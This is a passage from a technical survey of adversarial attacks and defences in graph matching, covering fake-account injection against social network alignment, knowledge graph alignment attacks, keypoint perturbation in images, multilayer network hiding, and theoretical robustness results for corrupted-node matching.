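| GroupSort | 25.0 | 24.5 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| IDRGM | 30.7 | 31.3 | 32.1 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 23.4 |

IDRGM scored highest in every test, including those on a third dataset of internet networks, beating the best alternative by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points. It still matched fewer than a third of the nodes correctly on AS and fewer than a quarter on DBLP. Removing either defence lowered its score, and removing the simplex test usually lowered it more than removing the separation of crowds. Ren and colleagues conclude that dispersion is the more serious threat, which is consistent with SSPGD succeeding without a density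 term.

Some of the results are hard to explain. On AS, IDRGM did better under GMA than under random changes, although GMA is supposed to be a far stronger attack. Even stranger, DGMC scored only 1.3% on AS under GMA here, but in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues it matched 45% of the nodes correctly with a third as many anchors. Matching three graphs is harder than matching two, but even if a success required three independent correct matches, 45% accuracy on each would give about 9%. DGMC may have had unsuitable inputs or settings in this test. If so, part of IDRGM's lead is due to weak competitors.

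The comparison also casts doubt on GMA's advantage over other attacks. Across nine matchers and three datasets, the spectral attack left fewer correct matches than GMA in 14 of 27 cases, and GMA left fewer in 11. Ren and colleagues ran the spectral attack with its developers' default settings, apparently without a matching loss. If so, edges chosen to degrade an embedding can disrupt graph matching about as well as edges chosen to disrupt matching. That would be more direct evidence that attacks transfer between tasks than the adapted attacks provide.

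None of these attacks was designed with IDRGM's simplex test in mind. An adaptive attacker could push the copies into an irregular shape, as in the example above, or arrange false groups of nodes in a regular shape.

Later defences from the same group do not use the simplex test. Zeru Zhang trains a network to read a node's altered row of the adjacency matrix entry by entry and output a cleaned version, which goes to an existing matcher. Using SSPGD attacks as training examples raised the precision of DGMC on AS from 58.2% to 62.4%. Zijie Zhang instead limits how far a change in a node's edges can move its vector, whichever attack produced the change. That limit addresses dispersion more directly than assembly, because in a crowded region even a small movement can put the wrong node closest.

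## How have accounts, knowledge graphs and images been mismatched?

The attacks in the last section flip edges between existing nodes, which few real attackers can do. Depending on what the matcher compares, an attacker can instead open accounts on a social network, edit an online encyclopaedia or alter a photograph.

### Fake accounts that outscore the real one

*An Effective Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment* (Jiang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPNIA, an attack on graph matching that only adds nodes. Its stated purpose is to protect privacy. Freely available tools can link a person's accounts on different sites and combine details such as their job, address and daily commute, but they reveal less when matching works badly.

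Earlier attacks on account matching changed links between existing users. One of them, LPS, uses random walks to find the links that matter most for matching, then removes or switches them. The preprint *A Low-cost, High-impact Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment* argues that only the account holders can change these links, so an attacker would have to persuade large numbers of strangers to change their friendships, or else hijack their accounts. Fake accounts are more practical because many users accept friend requests from strangers.

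Many account matchers score a pair of accounts, one on each site, by counting the people who are friends with both and whose own accounts on the two sites are known. Suppose Ana has five friends on the first site whose accounts on both sites are known, and three of them are also her friends on the second. Her two accounts score 3. If an attacker opens a fake account on the second site and befriends four of the five there, the fake account scores 4 with Ana's first account and outranks her real one.

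The attacker doesn't need to know which account on the second site is Ana's, because a fake account is the wrong match for everyone. It only has to beat the best real candidate. GMA, by contrast, needs the true pairs for its objective. DPNIA still needs both networks and the anchor pairs, from which it calculates how many links a fake account requires:

$$b=C_{\max}+\text{sign}(M-C_{\max})$$

$M$ is the number of Ana's matched neighbours, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest number of them that she shares with any real candidate. Here $M=5$ and $C_{\max}=3$, so $b=4$. If Ana were friends with all five people on both sites, a fake account could only tie with her real one.

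DPNIA attacks the most vulnerable people first. The measure of vulnerability uses both networks:

$$\lambda=\delta\,\frac{M-C_{\max}}{M+1}+(1-\delta)\,\frac{1}{C_{\max}+1}$$

The first fraction is large when the best candidate lacks many of the person's matched friends, and the second is large when a few links are enough for a candidate to be chosen. The setting $\delta$ balances the two. At $\delta=0.5$, Ana's vulnerability is 0.29, but it would be 0.08 if she had the same five friends on both sites.

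Attacking each person separately would waste links, because one fake account can compete for several people at once. If Ben and Cara have the same matched friends as Ana, the same four links may work against all three. DPNIA looks for such groups with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones:

1. Take two people and list the matched friends they share.
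2. If the list is long enough to beat the best real candidate for both, add another person and keep only the friends that all of them share.
3. Stop when the list becomes too short, and store each result so that no group needs a second calculation.
4. Link a fake account to the friends on the largest group's list, then move on to the next group until the budget runs out.

### What the fake accounts achieved

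The experiments used four pairs of networks. Two paired Foursquare with Twitter, and two, from the Higgs dataset, paired the friendships among a set of users with their mentions or retweets of one another. The matchers used 90% of the known pairs as anchors and were tested on the other 10%. Six of the nine competing attacks were simple rules for linking fake accounts, such as choosing popular users first. Jiang and colleagues adapted the other three, including LPS, from work on changing existing links so that they would add links from fake accounts. The results therefore don't compare DPNIA with link removal itself.

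The table shows Precision@30 (%) after each attack added 200 fake accounts to both networks, with an average of 200 links each. FRUI counts common matched neighbours, while IONE compares vectors.

| Data | Matcher | Clean | Random links | Best competing attack | DPNIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare–Twitter, large | FRUI | 67.8 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 42.5 |
| Foursquare–Twitter, small | FRUI | 85.0 | 68.8 | 61.9 | 26.4 |
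| Friendships–mentions | FRUI | 76.8 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Friendships–retweets | FRUI | 79.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| Foursquare–Twitter, large | IONE | 65.8 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Foursquare–Twitter, small | IONE | 86.5 | 98.2 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| Friendships–mentions | IONE | 73.6 | 94.0 | 68.4 | 64.9 |
| Friendships–retweets | IONE | 73.2 | 93.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

Across five matchers and all four datasets, DPNIA reduced Precision@30 by an average of 13.6 percentage points more than the best competing attack, and by 36.9 points more at most. For mean average precision (here, the average of one divided by the rank of the true match), the gaps were 14.7 and 26.5 points. When the attacker added 200 fake accounts to only one network, DPNIA's advantage in Precision@30 fell to 6.1 points on average and 19.6 at most.

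Attacking both networks also works better than attacking one when the total number of fake accounts is the same, as in the last section's comparison, which used 400 each time. This is likely because fake accounts on one site can be matched in place of real ones only when the matcher searches that site.

DPNIA's advantage came almost entirely from the four matchers that count shared neighbours. Against IONE, it beat the best competing attack by only 1.3 points on average. Random links even helped IONE on three of the four datasets, raising its precision on the small Foursquare–Twitter pair from 86.5% to 98.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra links gave poorly connected accounts better vectors.

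The attack is hard to call small, because the attacker adds about 40,000 links to each network and the smaller Twitter network has only 13,843. The average user in that network has about 18 links, so fake accounts with 200 would stand out. The network has only about 150 unmatched accounts, so the fake accounts outnumber the real candidates. The largest advantage, 36.9 points, came from the pair that includes this network. None of the experiments let the platform find and remove the fake accounts.

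The measure accounts for part of the effort, because at least 30 wrong accounts must outrank the true one to push it out of the top 30. Protecting a single person takes much less effort. Against a matcher that only counts common matched neighbours, 30 fake accounts with four links each, or 120 links in total, would be enough to hide Ana.

### Knowledge graphs in two languages

In cross-lingual alignment, a matcher pairs entities in two knowledge graphs, such as the Chinese and English versions of DBpedia. DBpedia draws its facts from Wikipedia, so false information there can end up in the graph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment* as the first study of attacks on this task. Their method, EAA, adds and removes relations between existing entities.

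EAA keeps GMA's density step and adds the remedy for vanishing gradients that SSPGD later reused. Its objective uses the anchor pairs, so the attacker doesn't need to know the hidden matches. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the vectors of two matching entities, the matcher's score for the pair is $e_1^\top e_2$. The attacker wants to know how this score responds to a change in $A_1$, the first entity's row of the adjacency matrix:

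$$\frac{\partial\log\sigma(e_1^\top e_2)}{\partial A_1}=\big(1-\sigma(e_1^\top e_2)\big)\,e_2^\top J$$

As before, $\sigma$ maps scores to the range from 0 to 1. $J$ contains the derivatives of $e_1$ with respect to the row. The gradient can vanish because the matcher is confident, which makes $1-\sigma$ tiny. It can also vanish because the network's output barely changes when its input does, which makes $J$ close to zero.

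EAA multiplies both vectors by a factor $\alpha$, which leaves the matches unchanged. A very large $\alpha$ makes $1-\sigma$ vanish, and a very small one makes $\alpha J$ vanish. EAA first sets $\alpha$ to one divided by the average singular value of $J$, so that on average the signal neither grows nor shrinks on its way back through the network. If $1-\sigma$ is still too small, EAA applies a second factor. To keep $1-\sigma$ above a chosen minimum $q$ (less than one half), this factor must satisfy

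$$\alpha<\sqrt{\frac1c\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

where $c$ is the highest score. With $c=10$ and $q=0.1$, the limit is 0.47. SSPGD, from Zeru Zhang's thesis, scales only one of the two vectors, so its limit has no square root.

The experiments matched Chinese, Japanese and French graphs with English ones. Each pair of graphs had 15,000 known matches, of which 30% served as anchors. The table shows Hits@1 (%) after each attack changed 5% of the relations.

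| Language | Matcher | Clean | Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Best of seven competing attacks | EAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | AttrGNN | 79.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Chinese | RNM | 84.1 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 52.5 |
| Chinese | REA | 79.2 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| Japanese | AttrGNN | 78.3 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 57.9 |
| Japanese | RNM | 87.2 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 61.8 |
| Japanese | REA | 79.9 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
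| French | AttrGNN | 91.9 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 64.3 |
| French | RNM | 93.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| French | REA | 81.2 | 78.1 | 69.5 | 68.1 |

The matchers in the GMA experiments were wrong about half the time on clean data, but attacks on matching also work against accurate matchers. EAA eliminated 16% to 38% of the correct matches found by matchers that were right at least 78% of the time on clean data.

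REA defends against attacks by looking for false anchors, but EAA does not change the anchors. REA still lost less accuracy than the other two matchers on the Japanese and French graphs, partly because its accuracy was lower than RNM's to begin with.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues designed their attack to disrupt link prediction, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it lowered Hits@1 for matching by 3 to 19 points. If Zhang and colleagues kept the attack's original objective, this would be a case of changes chosen for one task harming another. They don't say whether they did, and they include no random baseline to show how much damage a random 5% change would do.

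Zhang and colleagues recommend a limit of two or three changes per entity, which they say is below the average number of relations. They calculate that average, 2.3 to 2.9, by dividing the number of relations by the number of entities. But each relation involves two entities, so an average entity takes part in about five relations, and the limit allows an attacker to change about half of them.

At least one of the published scores must also be wrong. For AttrGNN on clean French data, the paper reports a Hits@1 of 0.919 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91. Mean reciprocal rank can't be lower than Hits@1, because every correct first choice counts as 1 in both averages.

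In tests against random changes, GMA and a spectral attack, the cleaning defence in Zhang's thesis improved precision over the alternatives by an average of 15.2% with SNNA, 20.3% with CrossMNA and 8.9% with DGMC. The alternatives included the Jaccard and SVD filters and ProGNN, all borrowed from node classification. The benefit of training on SSPGD examples varied. With DGMC on the DBLP co-author networks, this training raised precision only from 27.3% to 28.7%. The tests used internet maps, social sites and co-author networks, so they don't show whether the defence would protect knowledge graphs. Zhang also didn't redesign the attacks to get past the cleaning step.

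### Moving the points in a photograph

Visual graph matching finds corresponding points in two images, such as a horse's left ear. These points, called keypoints, are the nodes, and the program builds the edges from their positions. Moving a keypoint therefore changes which part of the image the program takes the node's features from, and it may also change which nodes are connected.

Ren, Bao and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that developed IDRGM, attacked matchers in this way in *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching*. In images of 256 by 256 pixels, their attack could move each keypoint by up to 8 pixels horizontally and vertically. It could also change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The table shows accuracy (%) on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, when the attacker took a single gradient step.

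| Matcher | Clean | Pixels changed | Keypoints moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGMv2 | 80.4 | 37.0 | 64.5 | 33.5 |
| NGMv2 with the defence | 81.1 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 67.4 |

Changing the pixels did more harm than moving the keypoints, and doing both did only slightly more harm than changing the pixels alone. The keypoint attack becomes stronger with more steps, and 20 steps reduced the accuracy of PCA-GM, another matcher, from 64.8% to 31.5%.

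This kind of matcher compares both nodes and edges. To test which comparison was more vulnerable, Ren and colleagues used the altered pixels for one and the clean image for the other. Accuracy fell to 56.1% when only the node comparison used altered pixels, and to 40.4% when only the edge comparison did. They suggest that edge errors do more harm because the graph neural network relies on the edges.

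The defence, ASAR-GM, trains the matcher on attacked images and adds a penalty that targets similar-looking keypoints, which are easy to confuse. IDRGM separates crowded nodes for a similar reason. Under a stronger, 50-step attack on both pixels and keypoint positions, a version of ASAR-GM kept 69.6% accuracy, while a matcher trained only on altered pixels kept 54.1%. The two did equally well when the attacker changed only pixels.

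The gain in accuracy on clean data is small. The defended NGMv2 was 0.7 points more accurate than the original, and PCA-GM gained 1.4 points from training on moved keypoints. Training NGMv2 on randomly moved keypoints, with the edges rebuilt to fit, left its accuracy at 80.4%, so the gain seems to depend on choosing harmful movements. With the full penalty, PCA-GM kept 44.2% accuracy under the combined attack, compared with 38.1% for training on moved keypoints alone, but its clean accuracy fell to 60.9%.

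These experiments let the attacker move keypoints directly. Someone who controls only the photograph would first have to fool the program that finds them.

### Networks with several kinds of edge

In a multilayer network, the same people can have several kinds of connection, such as emails and phone calls. There is little evidence on attacks against models that learn from all the layers together. The Higgs tests of DPNIA come close, because friendships, mentions and retweets are different connections among one set of users. But FRUI, the matcher attacked in these tests, treats the layers as separate graphs and tries to pair up their nodes. DPNIA reduced its Precision@30 by about half.

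*Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan, 2020) studies a related problem that involves no learned model. A person wants to stay in contact with a given group without ranking among the most central people in the network. They must keep every contact but can choose which layer to use for each one.

Suppose this person has six contacts. If they reach all six by email, their degree in the email layer is 6. If they reach three by phone instead, their degree is 3 in each layer, and anyone with four email contacts outranks them in an analysis of the emails. An analyst who sees both layers counts six contacts however the person divides them. The problem of hiding from such an analyst is therefore trivial when degree is the measure, because either every division hides the person or none does.

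Waniek and colleagues proved that the other five versions of the problem are NP-complete. These are hiding by degree from an analyst of single layers, and hiding from either kind of analyst by closeness (short distances to others) or betweenness (a position on many shortest paths). In their proof for betweenness in single layers, they construct a network in which the person must rank last in one layer, so the person's contacts there must all know one another already. The second layer can safely take all but $k$ of the contacts, so hiding requires finding $k$ contacts who all know one another, which is a classic hard problem.

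When a person hides by degree in single layers and may give up some contacts, a greedy method keeps at least half as many contacts as the best possible choice would. For betweenness, no efficient method can guarantee a result much better than keeping a single contact, unless P = NP. In experiments with simple strategies, measures that use the whole network were harder to manipulate than measures of separate layers, so an analyst with access to every layer is harder to deceive.

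### What each attacker controls

The table compares the four settings. For the three learned matchers, the last column gives one of the larger drops in the experiments above.

| Setting | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Budget | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social accounts (DPNIA) | New accounts and their links | Both networks and the anchors | 200 accounts with about 200 links each, per network | Precision@30 | 85.0% to 26.4% |
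| Knowledge graphs (EAA) | Relations between existing entities | The matcher's gradients and the anchors | 5% of relations | Hits@1 | 84.1% to 52.5% |
| Images | Colour values and keypoint positions | The matcher's gradients | 8 out of 255 per colour value, 8 pixels per keypoint | Share of keypoints matched correctly | 80.4% to 33.5% |
| Multilayer networks | The layer of each of one person's own links | The network and the ranking method | At least one link to each contact | Rank by centrality | No learned model |

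The drops don't show which kind of matcher is most fragile, because the tasks differ in difficulty. On the small Foursquare–Twitter pair, a random list of 30 candidates would contain the true account about 20% of the time before the attack. The example photographs of Ren and colleagues have between 5 and 14 keypoints, so random pairing would get roughly 7% to 20% right. In the knowledge graphs, a random guess among the 10,500 test entities would almost never be right. So the matcher attacked by EAA still did far better than chance after the attack, while FRUI, attacked by DPNIA, did not do much better than a random list from the original candidates.

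## Why are attacks on several graphs harder to analyse?

When Zhang and colleagues introduced GMA in 2020, they wrote that the weaknesses of graph matching are "much more difficult to study" than those of other graph tasks, because a matcher has to handle relations between graphs as well as inside each one. They offered no proof. The claim could mean that good matchings are hard to compute, that damage is hard to detect, that guarantees are hard to prove, or only that few researchers have tried.

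### Every pair affects the score of other pairs

A matcher that uses only edges looks for the matching $\pi$ under which two networks share the most edges:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_{i<j}A_{ij}\,B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the adjacency matrices. Each term of the sum is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are linked in the first network and their partners are linked in the second. Maximising the sum also minimises the disagreements between the two networks, because every extra shared edge removes two disagreements. This is a case of the quadratic assignment problem, in which the value of each choice depends on the others. The problem is NP-hard to solve and even to approximate (Li, 2024, *Robust Random Graph Matching in Dense Graphs via an Approximate Message Passing*).

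Graph matching is hard because the value of pairing Ana with an account depends on which accounts the matcher has chosen for her friends. If each pair of nodes had a fixed score regardless of the rest of the matching, this would be the linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms would find the best matching in roughly $n^3$ steps, or a billion for 1,000 nodes. Graph matching also has more possible answers than node classification. Two networks of 1,000 nodes have about $10^{2568}$ matchings, while there are about $10^{845}$ ways to give each of 1,000 nodes one of seven classes. But the count alone doesn't make the problem hard, since linear assignment has just as many matchings.

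In graph matching, one mistake can displace other pairs even if all other scores stay fixed, because no two people can have the same partner. For example, Ana, Ben and Cara each have a second account, and pairing each person with their own account scores 5. Pairing Ana with Ben's account, Ben with Cara's or Cara with Ana's scores 4, and every other pair scores zero. The true matching totals 15. If an attacker raises the score for Cara and Ana's account from 4 to 8, the three wrong pairs total 16, and all three people get the wrong account. In node classification, raising one node's score for one wrong class changes only that node's answer.

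Graph matching and community detection on a single graph both have this coupling, while node classification does not. In community detection, whether moving a person to another community raises modularity depends on which communities their friends are in, and finding the division with the highest modularity is also NP-hard.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. When two random networks are similar enough, fast algorithms provably find the true matching between them. According to Li, any fixed positive correlation between their edges is enough if the networks are dense, and a correlation above about 0.58 is enough if they are sparse.

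Many learned matchers compare node vectors instead of solving the quadratic problem, so an attacker can follow gradients much as on a single graph. The relaxed attack borrowed from node classification did about two-thirds as much damage as GMA, so attacking graph matching doesn't require an entirely new method, even if the best matching is hard to compute.

### An exchange that leaves no trace

The better evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim concerns detection. Take the five friends again, with the same friendships on two sites. On one site, an attacker exchanges all the links of Cara and Eli:

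| Person | Friends before | Friends after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cara | Ben, Eli |
| Ben | Ana, Cara | Ana, Eli |
| Cara | Ana, Ben, Dev | Dev |
| Dev | Cara, Eli | Cara, Eli |
| Eli | Dev | Ana, Ben, Dev |

The altered network is the original with two nodes' names swapped, so its degree distribution, eigenvalues and highest possible modularity are unchanged. Nettack's test on the degree distribution, for example, would show no difference. No test based only on this network's structure can detect the attack.

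Comparing the two sites doesn't help either, because the true matching now has four disagreements, while the matching that swaps Cara and Eli has none. Anchors for Ana, Ben and Dev would make things worse, because they would confirm that the account with Eli's name has all of Cara's friends. To notice the exchange, the operator needs information about Cara or Eli themselves, such as an anchor, a profile or an old copy of the network.

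The attack requires two edge flips for every neighbour that only one of the two people has, so four here. For two people with ten friends each and none in common, it would require 40, far more than the usual budget of the degree plus two. For two people with one friend each, it requires at most four. Under a realistic edge budget, the exchange is therefore practical mainly for people with few friends.

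*Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a more general problem with counting flips, which is that relabelling a graph's nodes can change a large share of its adjacency matrix without changing the graph. The paper therefore argues that the usual distances are unsuitable for tasks whose output should follow such a relabelling. Matching is one of these tasks. If Cara and Eli had really exchanged accounts, a matcher would be right to pair Cara with Eli's account, and the edges alone would not distinguish that case from an attack.

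The exchange can also affect community detection on a single site. If Cara and Eli belong to different communities, it moves each of them into the other's community without changing the modularity. But it does damage more often in matching, because exchanging two people in the same community doesn't change the detected groups, yet still produces two wrong matches unless their positions are indistinguishable. Random guesses would also be right half the time with two communities of equal size, but almost never when matching 1,000 people.

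### Why a cautious matcher still makes mistakes

In *Robust Graph Matching when Nodes are Corrupt*, Taha Ameen and Bruce Hajek proved a theorem about this exchange. Their adversary corrupts a number of nodes equal to a share $\gamma$ of the nodes in one network. A share $\lambda$ of the corrupted nodes is in the first network, and the rest are in the second. The adversary can rewire every link of a corrupted node.

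In the 2023 preprint, the adversary splits the corrupted nodes in one network into two halves and swaps each node in one half with a node in the other. According to the theorem, no matcher can then pick out a fixed share of the nodes, however small, and match all of them correctly. Leaving uncertain nodes unmatched doesn't prevent the errors, because the swapped nodes look exactly as convincing as the others.

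The version Ameen and Hajek published in 2024 replaces the exchange with a random shuffle of the corrupted nodes and limits the theorem to matchers that use only the structure of the networks. Both changes matter because a matcher that knew which nodes the adversary always exchanges could exchange them back. The new version also doubles the guaranteed share of wrong pairs. If 10% of the nodes in one network are corrupted, at least about 10% of the matcher's pairs will be wrong, compared with 5% in the preprint.

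Ameen and Hajek suggest that the owner of a social network could shuffle it in this way before publishing the data, so that nobody can reliably identify its users by matching it to another network. This would protect information attached to the accounts, such as medical records, because some records would be attached to the wrong positions. It would do less to protect the friendships, because someone who recognises Cara's position in the network still sees its links, even though the account there now has Eli's record.

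### Random corruption

Ameen and Hajek use random networks to find out how much a matcher can still recover. They start with a parent network of $n$ people in which each pair is linked with probability $p$. Each of the two observed networks keeps every parent link independently with probability $s$, so with $s=0.8$ a link in one network has an 80% chance of appearing in the other. They then hide the names in the second network by randomly reordering its nodes.

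In the milder of their two models, the adversary corrupts random nodes and redraws all their links at random, without looking at the networks. The largest share of nodes that any matcher can recover is

$$\alpha^*=1-\gamma+\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^2$$

This is the expanded form of $(1-\lambda\gamma)\big(1-(1-\lambda)\gamma\big)$, the chance that a person is corrupted in neither network. A corrupted node's links in one network carry no information about its links in the other, so a matcher can only guess its partner. Guessing the partners of all such nodes produces about one correct match in total on average, however many nodes there are.

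| Corrupted nodes, as a share of one network ($\gamma$) | Recoverable, all in one network | Recoverable, half in each network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.25% |
| 20% | 80% | 81% |
| 40% | 60% | 64% |

Splitting the corruption between the networks does slightly less harm than putting it all in one, because some people are corrupted in both, which wastes part of the adversary's budget.

The $k$-core estimator can reach this limit. It looks for the largest matching in which every matched node shares at least $k$ links with other matched nodes. Suppose the average degree in the parent network is $C\log n$ and only one network is corrupted. If $C$ is above $1/(s^2\alpha^*)$, the estimator matches all the uncorrupted nodes and leaves out all the corrupted ones, with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. With $s=0.8$ and 20% of the nodes corrupted, the threshold is 1.95, compared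 with 1.56 for clean networks. For 1,000 nodes, these thresholds correspond to average parent-network degrees of about 13.5 and 10.8. Random corruption therefore only moderately increases the amount of data a matcher needs.

The estimator also shows which nodes are corrupted, since it leaves them unmatched. Laboratory tests for protein interactions sometimes record false ones for a particular protein, and Ameen and Hajek suggest that matching the protein networks of two species could help to find such proteins.

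### An adversary who sees both networks

In the harsher model, the adversary sees both networks, picks any nodes and rewires their links in any way. After the shuffle described above, no matcher that uses only structure can tell which nodes are corrupted. But if only one network is corrupted, Ameen and Hajek prove that some of the matching survives. The maximum overlap estimator, which picks the matching with the most shared edges, recovers at least a share $\alpha$ of all nodes if

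$$\gamma<\frac{s(1-\alpha^2)}{4}$$

and the average degree is a large enough multiple of $\log n$. The formula comes from comparing the true matching's lead with the most that the adversary can take away:

1. On clean networks, the true matching shares about $n^2ps^2/2$ edges.
2. A matching that is right for only a share $\alpha$ of the nodes keeps about $\alpha^2$ of these, because both ends of an edge must be right. The true matching therefore leads by about $n^2ps^2(1-\alpha^2)/2$ edges.
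3. The adversary can reduce this lead only through the $\gamma n$ corrupted nodes and the nodes wrongly paired with them. In the untouched network, these have at most about $2\gamma n\times nps$ links between them.
4. The lead survives if the second number is smaller than the first, which gives the condition.

With $s=0.8$, the estimator is guaranteed to recover at least half the nodes if less than 15% are corrupted, and at least 90% if less than 3.8% are. The formula gives no guarantee once 20% are corrupted. The proved tolerance is lower for networks in which a fixed share of all pairs are linked. With $p=0.5$ and $s=0.8$, the guarantee of recovering half the nodes requires $\gamma$ to be below about 3%.

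These conditions are sufficient, so the estimator may also work when they are not met. The argument assumes that the adversary gains from every link it can affect, which a real attack may not achieve.

When both networks contain corrupted nodes, the guarantee no longer holds. The appendix describes a simple attack for $\lambda=1/2$ and an average degree of order $\log n$. The adversary corrupts $\gamma n/2$ people in each network, choosing different people in each, and divides everyone else into two equal groups. Within each network, the adversary links that network's corrupted people to everyone in one group, using the first group in the first network and the second group in the second.

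The new links are in different places in the two graphs, so they hardly help the true matching. But a wrong matching that pairs the two corrupted sets with each other, and the two groups with each other, aligns all the new links. Each of the $\gamma n/2$ corrupted people is linked to each of the $(1-\gamma)n/2$ people in a group, which gives $\gamma(1-\gamma)n^2/4$ shared edges.

The true matching shares only about $n\log n$ edges, so for any fixed $\gamma$ above zero the wrong matching shares more once $n$ is large enough. By the theorem, the fraction of correct pairs then falls below any fixed level, though a few pairs may still be correct by luck. Ameen and Hajek note that a similar attack works for any other division in which both networks contain corrupted nodes. Under random corruption, by contrast, dividing the corrupted nodes between the networks slightly reduced the damage.

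In practice this attack would be easy to see. With 1,000 people, $s=0.8$, $\gamma=0.1$ and a parent network with an average degree of 13.8, each observed network has about 5,500 links, and the adversary adds about 22,500 to each. Every corrupted person gains 450 links, while the average person had 11 before the attack. An operator could remove such accounts before matching. With $\gamma=0.01$, the wrong matching would gain only 2,475 shared links, while the true one has about 4,400, so the argument would fail for a network of this size.

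The theorem therefore shows that one estimator can fail completely, but not that every matcher must. Ameen and Hajek leave other estimators to future work.

### Robust algorithms that computers could run

Neither the $k$-core estimator nor the maximum overlap estimator runs in polynomial time, so they show what is possible with the data rather than what practical matchers achieve. Ameen and Hajek also simulated three fast matchers on networks of 1,000 nodes with $p=0.1$, corrupting random nodes in one network. The first compares the eigenvectors of the two networks, the second compares the degrees of each node's neighbours, and the third starts from nodes with unusual degrees. All three performed far below the guarantee for the $k$-core estimator. They are fragile even without an adversary because they need the two networks to be nearly identical.

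Li argues that such methods would probably fail if someone linked about $\sqrt n$ nodes to one another in both networks (100 nodes out of 10,000), because this would change the eigenvalues and the degree distribution too much. Li presented an algorithm to address this problem at a conference on learning theory in 2025, and describes it as the first efficient algorithm for matching random graphs that can withstand arbitrary changes among almost $n$ nodes, meaning $n$ divided by a power of $\log n$.

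The algorithm works on two tables of random numbers instead of ordinary networks. Each pair of nodes has a weight drawn from a bell curve, and the weights of true counterparts have a correlation $\rho$. It has five main steps:

1. Delete the rows and columns that have an unusually strong influence on the table's largest singular value, until that value is within the normal range for random data.
2. Guess a few matching pairs as a starting point, and repeat the whole procedure for every possible guess.
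3. Build a longer and longer vector for each node, so that the vectors of true counterparts match more closely than those of other pairs.
4. Solve a linear assignment problem on these vectors, which yields a matching that is almost entirely correct if the initial guess was right.
5. Correct the remaining mistakes and keep the matching on which the two tables agree best.

The third step reduces the hard quadratic problem to the easy linear one. If $\rho$ is a fixed positive number and the corrupted share shrinks faster than $1/(\log n)^{20}$, the algorithm recovers every pair with probability approaching 1.

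That condition is very strict. Read literally, $n/(\log n)^{20}$ reaches a single node only when $n$ is about $10^{39}$. The algorithm is also "efficient" only in the sense that its running time is polynomial in $n$. It would be impossible to run as written, because the power of $n$ is set by the number of starting pairs, which doesn't depend on $n$ but has a lower bound in the proof that contains a factor of $10^{30}$.

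Li's adversary is also weaker than the one in Ameen and Hajek's harsher model. It can change a weight only when both nodes are corrupted, so the unchanged weights between corrupted and honest nodes can still be used to identify the corrupted ones. It could not exchange Cara and Eli, because that requires changing their links to Ana and Ben. The algorithm can therefore recover every node without contradicting the theorem about exchanges. Its proof covers normally distributed weights but not networks in which a link is either present or absent.

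### The same problem in community detection

Theory for community detection has gone further. Li mentions a large body of work on algorithms that find communities even when an adversary changes a number of edges proportional to the number of nodes. Researchers have also studied corrupted nodes. They usually work with the stochastic block model, in which two people are linked with probability $a/n$ if they belong to the same community and $b/n$ if they don't. With two equal communities, an algorithm can do better than guessing on a clean network only if

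$$(a-b)^2>2(a+b)$$

This limit is called the Kesten-Stigum threshold. For example, $a=8$ and $b=2$ satisfy the condition, since 36 is more than 20, but $a=6$ and $b=3$ don't. Hua, Ding and colleagues (2023) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works down to this threshold even if an adversary rewires every link of a small fixed share of the nodes. Li's algorithm for matching tolerates only a share that shrinks as the network grows.

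Hua and colleagues require only that the communities be better than a guess, while Li requires every pair to be correct, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much harder matching is. As the exchange shows, no algorithm could meet Li's goal if the adversary could rewire all the links of the corrupted nodes.

Communities are easier to recover than a matching between two networks because everyone in a community provides evidence about the same few quantities, such as how often its members link to one another. A small number of corrupted people can't change these much. In matching, every person is effectively a separate class with one example in each network. If an adversary makes those two examples look unrelated, the matcher has no other example to use.

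### When nobody can check the answer

In vertex nomination, an analyst wants to find only a few people. The analyst knows them in one network and wants a ranked list of candidates from another, with their counterparts near the top. *Vertex Nomination, Consistent Estimation, and Adversarial Modification* (Agterberg, Park and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an analyst who looks for Instagram influencers on Facebook, where one influencer adds and drops friends to avoid being found.

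A ranking rule for vertex nomination is consistent for a kind of network if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the networks grow. Some ordinary classification methods are consistent for every kind of data, but an earlier theorem shows that no vertex nomination rule is consistent for every kind of network. For any rule, there are networks on which it almost always fails even though the best possible rule rarely does. This is true even if the analyst reads a list that grows with the network, as long as the list's share of the network shrinks towards zero.

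Attacks on several graphs are harder to analyse because the edges don't show how people's positions in the two networks correspond. If people who are popular on one site are usually popular on the other, a rule that ranks the most popular candidates first will find a popular person quickly. If they are usually loners on the other site, the same rule will rank the right person last. With the names hidden, the two networks can look the same in both cases.

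Using several rules together doesn't solve the problem. Agterberg and colleagues proved that dividing all kinds of network into the largest groups that a single rule can handle produces infinitely many groups. In this framework, an adversary only needs to move a network from a group that the analyst's rule can handle to one that it can't, which doesn't require destroying the information in the network.

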